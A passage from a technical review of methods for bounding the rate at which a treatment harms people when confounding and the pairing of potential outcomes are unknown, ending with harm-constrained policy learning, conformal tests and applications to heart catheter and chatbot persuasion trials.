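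To keep the calculation manageable, Bonvini and Kennedy assume that, among people with the same records, the confounded ones are no more or less likely to get the treatment or to do well. In Peña's population, the average effect stays positive under their formula until 61% of people are confounded. Without the assumption, 9.2% can be enough to reduce the effect to zero. This happens if the confounded people are all treated survivors who would have survived anyway, because the other treated people then have a survival rate of 0.111, the same as the untreated. Bonvini and Kennedy acknowledge that their simplified limits can be too narrow, so their method can show that a finding is fragile but not that it is robust.

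Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, removes this assumption for yes-or-no treatments and outcomes, and the 9.2% is what the resulting formulas give. The method is more general than that. For data with a limited number of categories, a computer searches for the highest and lowest effect that remain possible if an assumption fails for at most a share θ of people:

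P(assumption relaxed) ≤ θ.

The assumption can be that there is no unmeasured confounding, that no one responds to an encouragement by doing the opposite, or that the encouragement affects outcomes only through the treatment. Analysts can therefore compare very different assumptions on one scale. They first have to sort continuous outcomes into categories, and θ doesn't measure how severe each violation is.

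Duarte applies it to a claim that going from A-levels to a university degree made British voters about 10 percentage points less likely to support leaving the European Union. Without any limit on confounding, the effect in data on 13,229 people lies between −57 and +43 points. It remains negative as long as the confounded share is below 6.5%, or 5.75% after allowing for sampling error. The confounded part of the population is a mathematical device and need not match any identifiable group, so surveying voters would not directly show whether 6.5% is a lot.

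## Bounding the harm rate when both the confounding and the pairing are unknown

Limiting how strongly hidden factors affect treatment also limits how often treated people would have done well without treatment and how often untreated people would have done well with it. Combined with the recorded outcomes, these limits give an upper bound on the harm rate without any assumption about how each person's two outcomes are paired.

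### The combined limit

Among people with the same recorded characteristics, a share e got the treatment. As before, p1 and p0 are the observed rates of good outcomes among the treated and the untreated. From here on, q0 is the highest rate the treated could have had without treatment, and q1 is the lowest rate the untreated could have had with it, both under the chosen limit on confounding.

The argument behind Peña's limit carries over. The harmed share of the treated can exceed neither 1 − p1 nor q0, and the harmed share of the untreated can exceed neither p0 nor 1 − q1. Adding the two groups gives

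harm rate ≤ e · min(q0, 1 − p1) + (1 − e) · min(p0, 1 − q1).

Averaging over the recorded characteristics gives the limit for a population. Peña's limit, the closest published result, has M0 in place of q0 and m1 in place of q1. The version with Λ follows from the definitions, with q0 and q1 given by the formulas for the missing rates.

In 1,000 people from Peña's population, 240 get the treatment and 132 of them die, while 760 go untreated and 84 of them survive. With Λ = 2, at most 22.1% of the treated, or 53 people, would have survived untreated. The treatment can therefore harm at most those 53 and the 84 untreated survivors, or 13.7% of the population.

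| Λ | Highest q0 | Upper limit on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1.36 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| 1.5 | 0.166 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.221 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 0.164 |
| 4.75 | 0.525 | 0.210 |
| 5 or more | above 0.55 | 0.216 |

With Λ = 1, q0 equals p0 and q1 equals p1, so both minimums equal min(p0, 1 − p1), the Fréchet–Hoeffding limit. As Λ grows, q0 rises past 1 − p1 and 1 − q1 rises past p0. The combined limit then equals the assumption-free bound, e · (1 − p1) + (1 − e) · p0. It reaches this bound at a finite Λ, here 4.98, because by then the model allows that every treated person who died would have survived without treatment.

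The analyst who missed group membership and approved the treatment under a harm budget of 0.115 would have had to withdraw the approval at any Λ above 1.17. Still, most of the upper bound on the harm rate comes from the unknown pairing. The bound is 0.111 even with no confounding, and letting confounding double or halve the odds of treatment raises it by less than 0.03.

Only one missing rate matters in a given group, because the highest possible q0 is never below p0 and the lowest possible q1 is never above p1. If p0 is at most 1 − p1, as in Peña's population, the cap on the untreated is p0 and only q0 still needs a limit. If p0 is larger than 1 − p1, the cap on the treated is 1 − p1 and only q1 still needs a limit.

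Λ describes only the confounding that remains after accounting for the recorded characteristics, so its meaning changes when more are recorded. Suppose Peña's analyst can now record group membership but keeps Λ at 1.5 in case something else is hidden. The limit is then 0.11 for the majority and 0.36 for the minority, or 0.135 overall, which is higher than the 0.124 obtained without the record. The limit rises because a Λ of 1.5 previously included confounding by group membership, and now allows for that much confounding from other hidden characteristics alone. An analyst who records an important confounder should therefore lower Λ, and if nothing else is hidden, the limit falls to 0.12.

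### Sharpness under two readings of Λ

*A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness* (2025) distinguishes marginal sensitivity models, which compare the odds of treatment across the values of one potential outcome at a time, from joint models, which compare them across the values of both at once. Dorn and Guo's bounds on averages are the same under either kind of model, but harm depends on both potential outcomes, so the sharpness of bounds on the harm rate has to be checked separately.

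*Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) writes Tan's model directly as a limit on how much the distribution of a potential outcome may differ between people who got a treatment and people who did not. In this form the problem is a small linear programme like Tian and Pearl's, whose eight unknowns are the shares of the four types among the treated and among the untreated. The records require that

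- the always well and the helped add up to p1 among the treated,
- the always well and the harmed add up to p0 among the untreated,
- each set of four adds up to one.

In the marginal reading, the share who would do well without treatment may differ between the treated and untreated groups by at most a factor of Λ. The same limit applies to the share who would do badly without treatment, and to the corresponding shares with treatment. The joint reading is stricter because it applies the limit to each of the four types separately.

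Under the marginal reading, the combined limit is sharp almost by construction. The limits restrict only the separate outcome rates in each arm, so a programme can pair the outcomes within each arm as unfavourably as it likes. Under the joint reading, one has to show that some population reaches the limit while all four types obey it. This one does so for Λ = 2:

| Type | Among 240 treated | Among 760 untreated |
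|---|---|---|
| Always well | 0 | 0 |
| Helped | 108 | 390 |
| Harmed | 53 | 84 |
| Never well | 79 | 286 |

It matches the records, since 108 of the treated and 84 of the untreated survive. The harmed are 22.1% of the treated and 11.05% of the untreated, a ratio of exactly 2. For the helped and the never well, the ratio is about 0.88, well within the limits.

The same construction works for any records with p0 at most 1 − p1. It classes as harmed all the untreated who did well and as many of the treated as the limit permits, then divides the remaining untreated between the helped and the never well in the proportions found among the treated. Those two types then have the same ratio, which the formula for q0 keeps within bounds. Swapping the two arms handles the other case, so the upper limit is sharp under both readings.

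The value of Λ that an analyst has to defend depends on which variable it refers to. In Peña's population, Λ is 1.36 for each outcome separately, 1.58 for both outcomes together (if they are independent within each group) and 4.75 for minority membership. These values give upper limits on harm of 0.120, 0.126 and 0.210. All three limits are correct, and the confounding is the same in each case.

The lower limit works in the same way. Let q0′ be the lowest rate that the treated could have had without treatment, and q1′ the highest that the untreated could have had with it. Then

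harm rate ≥ e · max(q0′ − p1, 0) + (1 − e) · max(p0 − q1′, 0).

This limit is also sharp under both readings. It is zero whenever the treated did at least as well as the untreated, and otherwise it falls quickly to zero as Λ grows. In the catheter data that Wu and colleagues reanalysed, the unadjusted death rates were 38% with the catheter and 31% without it. These rates imply that the catheter harmed at least 7% of patients if Λ is 1, at least 3.7% if Λ is 1.1, and possibly none if Λ is 1.23 or more. Evidence that a treatment harms some patients can therefore be much more sensitive to unmeasured confounding than evidence that it harms few.

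### Why worst-case averages give a looser limit

Putting the highest μ0 and the lowest μ1 possible under Λ into min(μ0, 1 − μ1) gives a valid upper bound on the harm rate, but this bound can be looser than one that assumes nothing about confounding.

Suppose half of a group is treated, 90% of the treated do well, and 12% of the untreated do. With Λ = 1.5, q0 is 0.18 and q1 is 0.85. Then μ0 is at most 0.15 and μ1 is at least 0.875, so the shortcut gives a bound of min(0.15, 0.125) = 0.125. The assumption-free bound is tighter, at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.11.

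Out of 1,000 people, 50 were treated and did badly, and 60 were untreated and did well. Only these 110 people can be of the harmed type. The shortcut mistakenly gives 125 because it counts everyone who would do badly with treatment, which includes the 50 treated patients and up to 75 untreated ones. But only 60 untreated people did well, so at least 15 of those 75 did badly without treatment, and the treatment could not have harmed them.

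The shortcut takes the smaller of two averages, while the combined limit takes the smaller term separately for the treated and the untreated and then averages. The combined limit is therefore never larger than the shortcut, because the average of the smaller terms cannot exceed the smaller of the averages. In this example the combined limit is 0.11, and it already reaches that value at Λ = 1.2. In Peña's population the two methods agree until Λ is about 5. Beyond that, the shortcut keeps rising and reaches 0.324 when there is no limit on confounding.

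### Other models of confounding

Any assumption that caps the missing rates can take the place of Λ. With Rosenbaum's Γ, the limits come from Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors*. To find the lowest average that the untreated could have had with treatment, they fit the treated people's outcomes with a lopsided squared error, in which outcomes below the fitted value count Γ times as much as outcomes above it. For a yes-or-no outcome the answer is a rule about odds:

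odds of q0 = Γ × odds of p0, and odds of q1 = odds of p1 ÷ Γ.

Under Γ, the worst cases for the two averages may not be able to occur together. The lower limit on harm uses both missing rates, so it can be too low. The upper limit is unaffected because it uses only one.

*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) limits the difference between probabilities instead of the ratio between odds. Among people with any given value of a potential outcome, the chance of getting a particular treatment may differ from the overall chance by at most c. In Peña's population, people who would survive untreated have a 30% chance of treatment, compared with 24% overall, so c is 0.06. Their chance of going untreated is then at least 70%. Since 84 per 1,000 people are untreated survivors, at most 84 ÷ 0.7 = 120 per 1,000 would survive untreated, so μ0 is at most 0.12, which is the correct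 value.

A model can also restrict both sides of the confounding. Zhang, Xu and Tan (2025), in *Enhanced Marginal Sensitivity Model and Bounds*, keep Λ and add a limit on how far the hidden factor may move the average outcome. The gain for harm can be large. Suppose an epidemiologist sets Λ at 4.75 for minority membership and also knows that no group of untreated patients survives less than 10% of the time, so that m0 is 0.1. Survival up to that level is common to everyone and cannot be concentrated among the treated. Only the excess, 0.111 − 0.1, can be, and by at most a factor of 4.75:

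q0 = m0 + Λ · (p0 − m0) = 0.1 + 4.75 × 0.0105 = 0.15.

This is the true rate. If the epidemiologist knew only that m0 is at least 0.08, q0 would be 0.225 and the upper limit on harm would be 0.138, still far below the 0.210 obtained from Λ alone.

| What the analyst limits, at its true value in Peña's population | Highest q0 | Upper limit on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of membership on treatment, Λ = 4.75 | 0.525 | 0.210 |
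| Effect of membership on treatment, Γ = 6 | 0.427 | 0.187 |
| Highest untreated survival in any group, M0 = 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.156 |
| Gap between missing and observed rates, d = 0.0395 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| Λ = 4.75 and lowest untreated survival m0 = 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.120 |

The fourth row looks best for the least effort because d restates the answer. The last row uses two facts that an epidemiologist might know. It does well partly because the example has only one hidden factor, with two levels. With many hidden factors, m0 could be close to zero, and the second limit would then add little.

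Some analysts specify how the unseen outcomes differ from the observed ones among people with the same records, without modeling the treatment decision. *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects* (Chang, Miles and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses a model of this kind, which gives the missing rates directly. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) caps the average strength of the confounding rather than the maximum, which gives tighter limits on average outcomes. But the combined limit needs a cap on the confounding within each group of people with the same records. If only the population average is capped, the confounding could be concentrated in the groups where it permits the most harm, and the analyst would have to search for the worst distribution of confounding across groups.

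### Adding a limit on ρ

Experts who can say something about the pairing can use it here too. For given averages, the harm rate is μ0(1 − μ1) − ρ · s, where s depends on the averages. For any fixed ρ that the averages permit, this expression rises with μ0 and falls with μ1. The worst case is therefore the highest μ0 combined with the lowest μ1 that the confounding model allows. If ρ is at least ρL, the harm rate is at most

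μ0(1 − μ1) − ρL · s, evaluated at those two averages,

and at most the combined limit, whichever is smaller. The cap by the combined limit is necessary, because the formula for ρ uses only averages and shares the shortcut's weakness.

In Peña's population, the averages at Λ = 2 are 0.137 for μ0 and 0.279 for μ1. Assuming only that ρ is not negative lowers the upper limit on the harm rate from 0.137 to 0.137 × 0.721 = 0.099. If experts judge that ρ is at least 0.2, the limit falls to 0.068. The true harm rate is 0.066 if the two outcomes are independent within the majority and within the minority. Assuming a non-negative ρ and no hidden confounding gives a limit of 0.061, which is below the true rate. Allowing for confounding with Λ = 1.36 raises that limit to 0.077, which is above it.

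When we relax two assumptions, we can ask which combinations of relaxations still support a decision. Masten and Poirier call the boundary of these combinations a breakdown frontier. The last column below gives one for a harm budget of 10%.

| Λ | Upper limit, any pairing | Upper limit if ρ ≥ 0 | Lowest ρ that guarantees harm of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.061 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.124 | 0.082 | −0.11 |
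| 2 | 0.137 | 0.099 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.216 | 0.178 | 0.50 |

Without any limit on ρ, the treatment fails this budget even if there is no unmeasured confounding. An expert who is sure that ρ is not negative can defend the treatment for any Λ up to about 2. Beyond that, the larger Λ is, the stronger the claim about the pairing must be.

Masten and Poirier drew their own frontiers for continuous outcomes. Their baseline assumption about the pairing is rank invariance, under which each person would hold the same rank in the outcome distribution with and without treatment, and they let it fail arbitrarily for a share t of people. They applied this to former child soldiers in northern Uganda, where military service might raise some people's wages by teaching skills and lower others' by reducing their schooling and causing trauma. They found that weak claims about the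 share who benefit are robust to failures of both assumptions at once. Some stronger claims are fairly robust to failures of rank invariance but not necessarily to failures of random assignment. For a claim about the average effect, the frontier is a vertical line, because the average effect doesn't depend on the pairing.

The two readings of Λ can give different limits once ρ is restricted. Under the joint reading, the harm rate can reach the assumption-free bound of 0.216 only if nobody is always well and nobody is never well, which makes ρ as negative as it can be. Assuming a non-negative ρ therefore lowers the limit however large Λ is. Under the marginal reading, this assumption lowers the limit only until Λ reaches about 6.5, from which point a population with a non-negative ρ can have a harm rate of 0.216. The table's values for Λ up to 3 are sharp under both readings, but the 0.178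 at Λ = 5 is sharp only under the marginal one.

### A copula method for ordered outcomes

He and Li (2026), in *Causal inference with ordinal outcomes*, vary the pairing and the confounding together for outcomes with several ordered levels, such as disease stages. They join the outcome distributions with and without treatment using a copula, a formula that combines two distributions into a joint one and has a parameter for how strongly the two outcomes are associated. They call this parameter ρ, but it is not the correlation used above. Its scale depends on the copula, so they recommend reporting Kendall's τ instead, a rank correlation between −1 and 1 that has the same meaning for every copula they consider.

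If there is no unmeasured confounding, the data determine the share of people whom the treatment helps or harms once the analyst fixes a formula for the pairing and its strength, τ. Varying τ gives a curve of estimates that stays inside the worst-case bounds. In simulations with 1,000 people and a true τ of 0.5, the 95% confidence intervals covered the true share helped in 95.6% of runs. With the wrong formula and the right τ, coverage was still 96.0%. With the right formula and a τ of about 0.67, the estimate was biased by 2.6 percentage points and coverage fell to 88.4%. So the strength of the pairing, which cannot be learned from any data, matters more than the formula.

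He and Li use Γ for hidden confounding. At each level of the outcome, they apply the odds rule above to find the highest and lowest possible share of people at or below that level, and put these limits into the copula. For each τ, they report the largest Γ at which the conclusion still holds.

They apply the method to Chinese survey data on people aged 16 to 31 and ask whether being an only child affects psychological health, which respondents rated on five-point scales. The measure is the share of people whom only-child status helps minus the share it harms. With a yes-or-no outcome, this difference would equal the average effect and would not depend on the pairing, but with five levels it does. The table lists the groups in which the share harmed exceeds the share helped over the whole range of τ and under both formulas they tried.

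| Group | Outcome | Largest Γ at which the conclusion holds |
|---|---|---|
| Urban women | Desperation | 1.83 |
| Urban men | Desperation | 1.63 |
| Rural women | Confidence | 1.53 |
| Urban women | Confidence | 1.51 |
| Rural men | Confidence | 1.34 |
| Urban men | Anxiety | 1.29 |

These thresholds could be too high or too low. They compare estimated limits with zero, so allowing for sampling error would lower them, and the urban groups have only about 400 people each. But the limits under Γ are wider than they need to be, which can make the Γ thresholds too low. Suppose an outcome has three equally common levels and Γ is 2. The odds rule then allows up to 50% of people at the lowest level and up to 80% at the lowest two, which makes the shares 50%, 30% and 20%. The lowest level is now 2.5 times as common as the highest, more than Γ permits. Each limit is possible on its own, but the method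 combines them even when they can't all hold together. This does not happen with a yes-or-no outcome, or with Λ, where a single worst case produces all the limits together.

The conclusions depend more on the assumption about the pairing than on the one about confounding. When He and Li compute worst-case bounds without a copula, the confidence intervals include zero for every group and outcome, even assuming no unmeasured confounding. An analyst who doubts that either copula describes how people's two potential outcomes are related can conclude nothing from these data at any Γ.

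### What estimation needs

The combined limit has a convenient form for estimation. Under Λ, each person contributes one term, which depends on whether they got the treatment:

treated: min( 1 − p1(X), Λ · p0(X), 1 − (1 − p0(X))/Λ )

untreated: min( p0(X), Λ · (1 − p1(X)), 1 − p1(X)/Λ ).

The upper limit is the average over everyone, without multiplying by the propensity score. It averages minimums like those for which Kallus developed average hinge effects, and it can be estimated the same way, by picking each person's smallest estimated term and then correcting the average for errors in the outcome model.

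Where the smallest term for the treated is 1 − p1(X), no model is needed, and the analyst counts the treated people who did badly. Where it is Λ · p0(X), the analyst predicts how untreated people with those characteristics fare, and corrects the prediction with the untreated people's actual results. Each untreated person adds

Λ · e(X)/(1 − e(X)) · (Y − p0(X)),

in which the odds of treatment reweight the untreated to resemble the treated. As with Kallus's limits, the result stays valid in large samples if either the propensity score or the outcome model is right, provided that Λ is large enough. In observational data nobody knows the propensity score in advance, which removes the guarantee that a trial provides.

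Yadlowsky and colleagues show that, for ordinary confidence intervals to work in their setting, the models' errors must shrink faster than the fourth root of the sample size grows. This means the errors must more than halve when the sample becomes sixteen times as large. Many machine learning methods can achieve this.

Limits on ρ and copulas require a more accurate outcome model. The resulting bounds depend nonlinearly on the average outcomes, and in He and Li's analysis the outcome model's errors enter as squares as well as in products with the propensity score's errors, so a perfect propensity score doesn't make up for a bad outcome model. With random forests and 200 people, He and Li's 95% intervals covered the truth 88.4% of the time.

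The usual normal approximation can also fail when two terms are almost equal for many people, because the limit has a corner there. In Peña's population, this happens at a Λ of 4.98, where the combined limit meets the assumption-free bound. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (Ben-Michael, 2025) offers two estimators for limits found by solving a linear programme at each value of the recorded characteristics. One solves the programme with estimated inputs, then corrects the resulting errors using the solver's output, which gives the change in the limit for a small change in each input. The other replaces the programme with a smooth approximation, which removes the corners but adds a small, controllable error.

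The eight-share programme fits this framework because the method lets the analyst estimate both the constraints, which contain p1 and p0, and the weights e and 1 − e on the two harmed shares. The analyst does not have to derive a new formula after adding a linear restriction, such as Peña's cap on the share who do well either way. The programme cannot directly include a limit on ρ, because that limit is not linear when the averages are unknown.

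Knowing the causal graph can reduce the sampling error further. Chang and colleagues show that if the graph implies that two recorded characteristics are independent, perhaps given others, one can use that independence to reduce an estimator's variance. They prove this for estimators in general and apply it to bounds on average effects, including the effect of a job training programme on earnings. This makes the estimates of the bounds more precise, but the width of the bounds themselves still depends on Λ and the unknown pairing, however large the sample.

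## Learning policies with a limit on harm when all confounders are measured

A worst-case limit on harm can rule out treating everyone but still allow treating some groups. The problem is then to find the policy with the best average outcome among those whose harm rate is at most α. Most researchers on this problem assume unconfoundedness. The success rates μ0(x) and μ1(x) can then be estimated from the data, and only the pairing of the two potential outcomes within each person remains unknown.

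### The best policy for a given budget

Write τ(x) = μ1(x) − μ0(x) for the average effect in a group. Let h(x) be the group's harm rate, or the limit on it that the analyst has chosen to use. A policy's average outcome is E[Y(0)] + E[π(X) · τ(X)], and only the second part depends on the policy. The problem is therefore to

maximise E[π(X) · τ(X)] subject to E[π(X) · h(X)] ≤ α.

Treating a group brings a gain of τ and uses up h of the budget. Someone filling a bag that can hold only so much weight would start with the goods worth most per kilogram, and the same reasoning applies here. The best policy treats people when

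τ(x) > β · h(x).

If treating every group with a positive average effect keeps the harm rate within the budget α, then β is zero. Otherwise β is the value at which the policy's harm rate is exactly α.

The proof is short. Call this policy π*, and let π be any other policy that respects the budget. Since π* treats exactly the people for whom τ − βh is positive, no policy has a higher average of π · (τ − βh). Rearranging gives

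E[π*τ] − E[πτ] ≥ β · (α − E[πh]) ≥ 0,

so π has no better average outcome than π*. Wu, Jiang and Luo prove a version of this result for a known harm rate, and Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, prove one for the worst-case limit.

Suppose a population consists of four equally large groups.

| Group | Good outcome without treatment | Good outcome with treatment | Average effect τ | Worst-case harm h | τ ÷ h |
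|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 5% | 4.0 |
| B | 35% | 85% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| C | 20% | 45% | 25 points | 20% | 1.25 |
| D | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 40% | 0.25 |

Treating everyone would raise the success rate by 26 points but could harm 20% of people. With a 5% limit on harm, the best policy treats groups A and B and raises the success rate by 17.5 points. Any β between 1.25 and 3.3 gives this policy. Group A has the highest priority even though its average effect is less than half of group B's, because the treatment can harm only people who would do well untreated, and group A has very few of them.

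### Budgets and unequal weights

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, reach the same rule without a budget. They start from a doctor who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Suppose helping a patient is worth g and harming one costs l. If the treatment itself costs nothing, the doctor should treat when g times the share helped exceeds l times the share harmed. The share helped is τ + h, so the condition becomes

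τ(x) > (l/g − 1) · h(x).

This is the budget rule with β = l/g − 1. In the example, a 5% budget is equivalent to counting each harmed person as between 2.25 and 4.3 helped people.

If the budget in the example doubles to 10%, the policy also treats group C, and the implied weight on harm falls to between 1.25 and 2.25. The same budget would imply a different weight in a different population, so Wu, Jiang and Luo suggest calculating the budgets that correspond to several weights before settling on one. Their printed formula for the conversion contains an algebraic mistake. It requires benefit to weigh more than harm, and with equal weights the resulting policy would treat nobody. The formula above follows directly from the definitions.

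Since h is unknown, Ben-Michael and colleagues look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a comparison policy. When the comparison is treating nobody, and harm weighs more than benefit, the solution is the budget rule with h set to its worst-case limit. They also compare with the policy that someone who knew the true harm rates would choose. That solution has several cases, but for a treatment that costs nothing they reduce to the same rule with β halved. In a group with a positive average effect, the true harm rate lies between zero and the worst-case limit, and halving β balances the loss from treating when harm is at its limit against the loss from not treating when harm is zero. If each harm counts as three benefits, so that β is 2, the comparison with treating nobody leads to treating groups A and B, and the comparison with the fully informed policy adds group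 C.

They apply these rules to the intensive-care data on right heart catheters and estimate that the catheter raised 30-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points on average. One set of rules uses only a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient has a do-not-resuscitate order. With equal weights on harm and benefit, the rule assigns the catheter to patients without such an order whose estimated chance of survival is below 50%. As the weight on harm rises to twice the weight on benefit, the rule that compares against treating nobody assigns the catheter to fewer patients and eventually to none. The rule based on the fully informed policy changes less.

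An analysis with a larger set of clinical variables shows the trade-off between the two kinds of error. Using the catheter on almost nobody could deny a life-saving procedure to as many as 25% of patients, and using it on almost everyone could cause the deaths of as many as 30%. A policy cannot reduce one of these worst-case figures without raising the other.

### Which harm rate should count against the budget

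An analyst who plans for the worst-case limit is safe whatever the joint distribution of the two outcomes, but may withhold a useful treatment. Wu, Jiang and Luo compare this with less cautious choices. The main alternative is to assume a lower limit on ρ. If experts judge that ρ is not negative, then h is μ0(1 − μ1).

In the example, this assumption lowers the upper bounds on harm to 3.75%, 5.25%, 11% and 20% for groups A to D. Treating A, B and C then meets the 5% limit exactly, and the gain rises from 17.5 points to nearly 24. But if the assumption is wrong, the same policy could harm 10% of people, twice the limit. According to Jin and Egami, Li et al. (2023) also assume a non-negative correlation when they maximise the average outcome subject to a limit on harm.

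Wu, Jiang and Luo also propose controlling the worst case "with high probability". They find the value that the worst-case limit stays below for, say, 90% of people, and lower everyone else's limit to that value. They state that the harm rate will then be within the budget with a probability of at least 90%. The argument does not support this, because the 90% is a share of people, not the probability that the policy's overall harm rate is within the budget. Suppose the worst-case limit is 2% for 90% of people and 45% for the rest. With a 5% budget, the method would lower the 45% to 2% and approve treating everyone, although the treatment could harm 6.3% of people.

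They test their rules on simulated samples of 1,000 people, with a harm budget of 5%. An unrecorded trait links the two potential outcomes, with a strength that varies from zero to strong. A rule that treats everyone with a positive estimated effect harms about 15% of people. Their methods reduce this to about 5%, while the share of good outcomes falls only from 0.56 to 0.52. The rule that assumes ρ is at least 0.1 slightly exceeds the budget when the trait has no effect, because ρ is then zero. When the trait links the outcomes, this rule has the best average outcome of those that stay within the budget.

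However, the simulated outcomes follow exactly the type of regression model that the analysis fits, so the simulations do not show what happens when that model is wrong.

In the heart catheter data, the estimated harm rate of the doctors' actual choices is between 5.5% and 7.9%, depending on the assumption about ρ. With a 5% limit on harm, the worst-case rule assigns the catheter to about as many patients as the doctors did (38% to 40%), but to different patients, with lower estimated harm and higher estimated survival. With a 2% limit, it assigns the catheter to far fewer patients.

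Another result casts doubt on the fitted models. The rule that ignores harm would use the catheter on 75% of patients, which implies that the catheter helps those patients on average. Since the catheter lowers survival by about five percentage points overall, survival among the remaining quarter would have to fall by at least 20 points on average. Such a large loss is possible, but the regression, which the other rules also use, may have misjudged who benefits.

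### Testing each person for harm

A badly fitted outcome model can cause a policy to exceed its harm budget, even when the budget limits worst-case harm. Jin and Egami avoid this with a conformal method. Conformal methods rank each new case among comparable earlier cases, called the calibration set, and their guarantees do not require any model to be correct. For each person, Jin and Egami's method tests the hypothesis that the treatment would cause harm, and assigns the treatment only if the data provide enough evidence against that hypothesis.

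To train the policy, the analyst sets aside part of the data to estimate μ0 and μ1. The analyst then uses these estimates to score each person by the ratio in the optimal rule, which is the estimated average effect divided by the estimated worst-case harm.

Nobody can observe harm directly, so Jin and Egami label people using the same proxy as Tian and Pearl's bound. The proxy marks anyone who got the treatment and did badly, or went untreated and did well. This group includes everyone who was harmed, along with many people who were not.

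Counting both treated people who failed and untreated people who succeeded as possibly harmed would overstate harm, so the method uses only one arm for each kind of person. The calibration set includes only treated people where the estimated failure rate with treatment, 1 − μ1, is at most the estimated success rate without it, μ0, and only untreated people elsewhere. If the estimates are right, the share of possibly harmed people in each group of the calibration set equals min(μ0, 1 − μ1), the worst-case limit on harm.

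**Decision.** For each new person, the analyst calculates

p = (1 + number of suspects in the calibration set who score at least as high as the new person) ÷ (1 + size of the calibration set).

The person gets the treatment if p is at most α and the estimated effect is positive. In effect, p estimates the worst-case harm rate of a policy that treats everyone who scores at least as high as this person.

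Suppose the calibration set has 199 people and the budget is 5%. The new person gets the treatment if no more than nine suspects have scores equal to or higher than theirs, since (1 + 9)/200 is 5%.

To see why this controls harm, suppose we knew whom the treatment harms, added the new person to the 199, and ranked the harmed people among the 200 by score. In a trial that assigns treatment by a fair coin, everyone has the same chance of entering the calibration set, so the new person is equally likely to be any of the 200. The chance that the new person is harmed and also has one of the ten highest scores among the harmed is therefore at most 10 in 200, or 5%. The method counts suspects instead of harmed people, which can only raise p and make treatment less likely.

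The result holds at any sample size and does not depend on accurate estimates. If the models are poor, the method treats the wrong people or too few people, but it stays within the limit on harm. Jin and Egami extend the result to trials in which the chance of treatment varies with known characteristics. They weight each person in the calibration set by one over the chance that someone like them entered it. They also prove that if the outcome models become accurate as the sample grows, the average outcome approaches that of the best policy under the worst-case limit.

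The guarantee holds on average over possible trials, so the policy learned from a particular trial may exceed the budget. With 199 people in the calibration set and accurate models, the policy's worst-case harm rate would vary from trial to trial around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. A larger calibration set reduces this variation. With fewer than 19 people in the set, p cannot be as low as 5%, so nobody would get the treatment.

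The limit also applies only to the population as a whole, so harm could be concentrated in one group. To limit harm within a particular group, an analyst can run the procedure using calibration data from that group alone.

In observational data, the chances of treatment are unknown, so the analyst has to estimate the weights. Jin and Egami then adjust these estimates until the weighted calibration set closely matches the full sample on both the estimated worst-case harm among people the policy would treat and the initial estimate of the weights. With enough data, the harm rate is at most α if either the weights or the estimated limits on harm are right. If the errors of both shrink at least as fast as n^(-1/4), where n is the sample size, any excess over α shrinks as fast as ordinary sampling error.

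This double robustness protects against a badly fitted model but not against an unmeasured confounder. The method still requires unconfoundedness, as do the optimal rule and every other method discussed here.

### Simulations and a study of conspiracy beliefs

Jin and Egami tested the method with a harm budget of 10% in four simulated settings. Samples ranged from 500 to 2,000 people, and in two of the settings the analyst could not see all the characteristics that affect outcomes. They paired each person's outcomes in the most harmful way the averages allow. The conformal method kept the harm rate at about 10% throughout, while three other methods exceeded it by a wide margin:

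- a small decision tree that maximises the average outcome and ignores harm
- the method of Li et al., which assumes a non-negative correlation
- a rule that estimates each person's worst-case harm and treats those with the lowest estimates until the estimated total reaches 10%

The decision tree has no safeguard against harm, and the simulation deliberately violates Li et al.'s assumption, so neither failure is surprising. The estimation rule's failure is more informative, because the rule allows for the same worst case as the conformal method and differs mainly in relying on its model to be accurate. A rule that selects the people with the lowest estimated harm also tends to select those whose harm the model underestimates. Wu, Jiang and Luo's worst-case rule also relies on estimated limits, so it has the same weakness when the model fits poorly.

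In simulated observational data with a 5% budget, the method stayed within the budget when either the outcome model or the propensity model was right, and when flexible machine learning models estimated both. When both models were wrong, in a case Jin and Egami designed to make the method fail, it could exceed the budget, but only moderately. They note that in many other cases, counting suspects instead of harmed people is cautious enough to compensate for wrong weights.

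They also apply the method to a randomised trial published in 2024, in which participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and then talked with an AI chatbot. The chatbot tried to talk some of them out of the theory and had a neutral conversation with the others. Jin and Egami define a good outcome as a belief score below 50 afterwards, so a participant is harmed if their score would be below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. They set a harm budget of 2.5% and test the policies on 667 participants whose data they did not use to build them.

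| Policy | People treated | Estimated limit on harm | Estimated share with a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Conformal, best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |

The method could treat more than 90% of participants under a strict limit on harm, mainly because few people gave up the belief after a neutral conversation, so the persuasive conversation could harm few people. It prioritized people with firm initial beliefs, for whom the estimated effect was large relative to the possible harm.

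The evidence that treating everyone would exceed the harm budget is weak. The 3.9% is an upper limit on harm, not an estimate of it, and with a standard error of 1.1 points, it is only about 1.3 standard errors above the 2.5% budget. The policy with the best average outcome leaves out 62 people. By the estimates in the table, leaving them out results in about 13 fewer good outcomes overall and avoids at most 10 harms.

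### Changing a policy that is already in use

Most hospitals already treat some patients, often choosing among several drugs. Scauda and colleagues therefore measure harm against the existing policy, as in Kallus's general bounds, and ask which patients to switch first.

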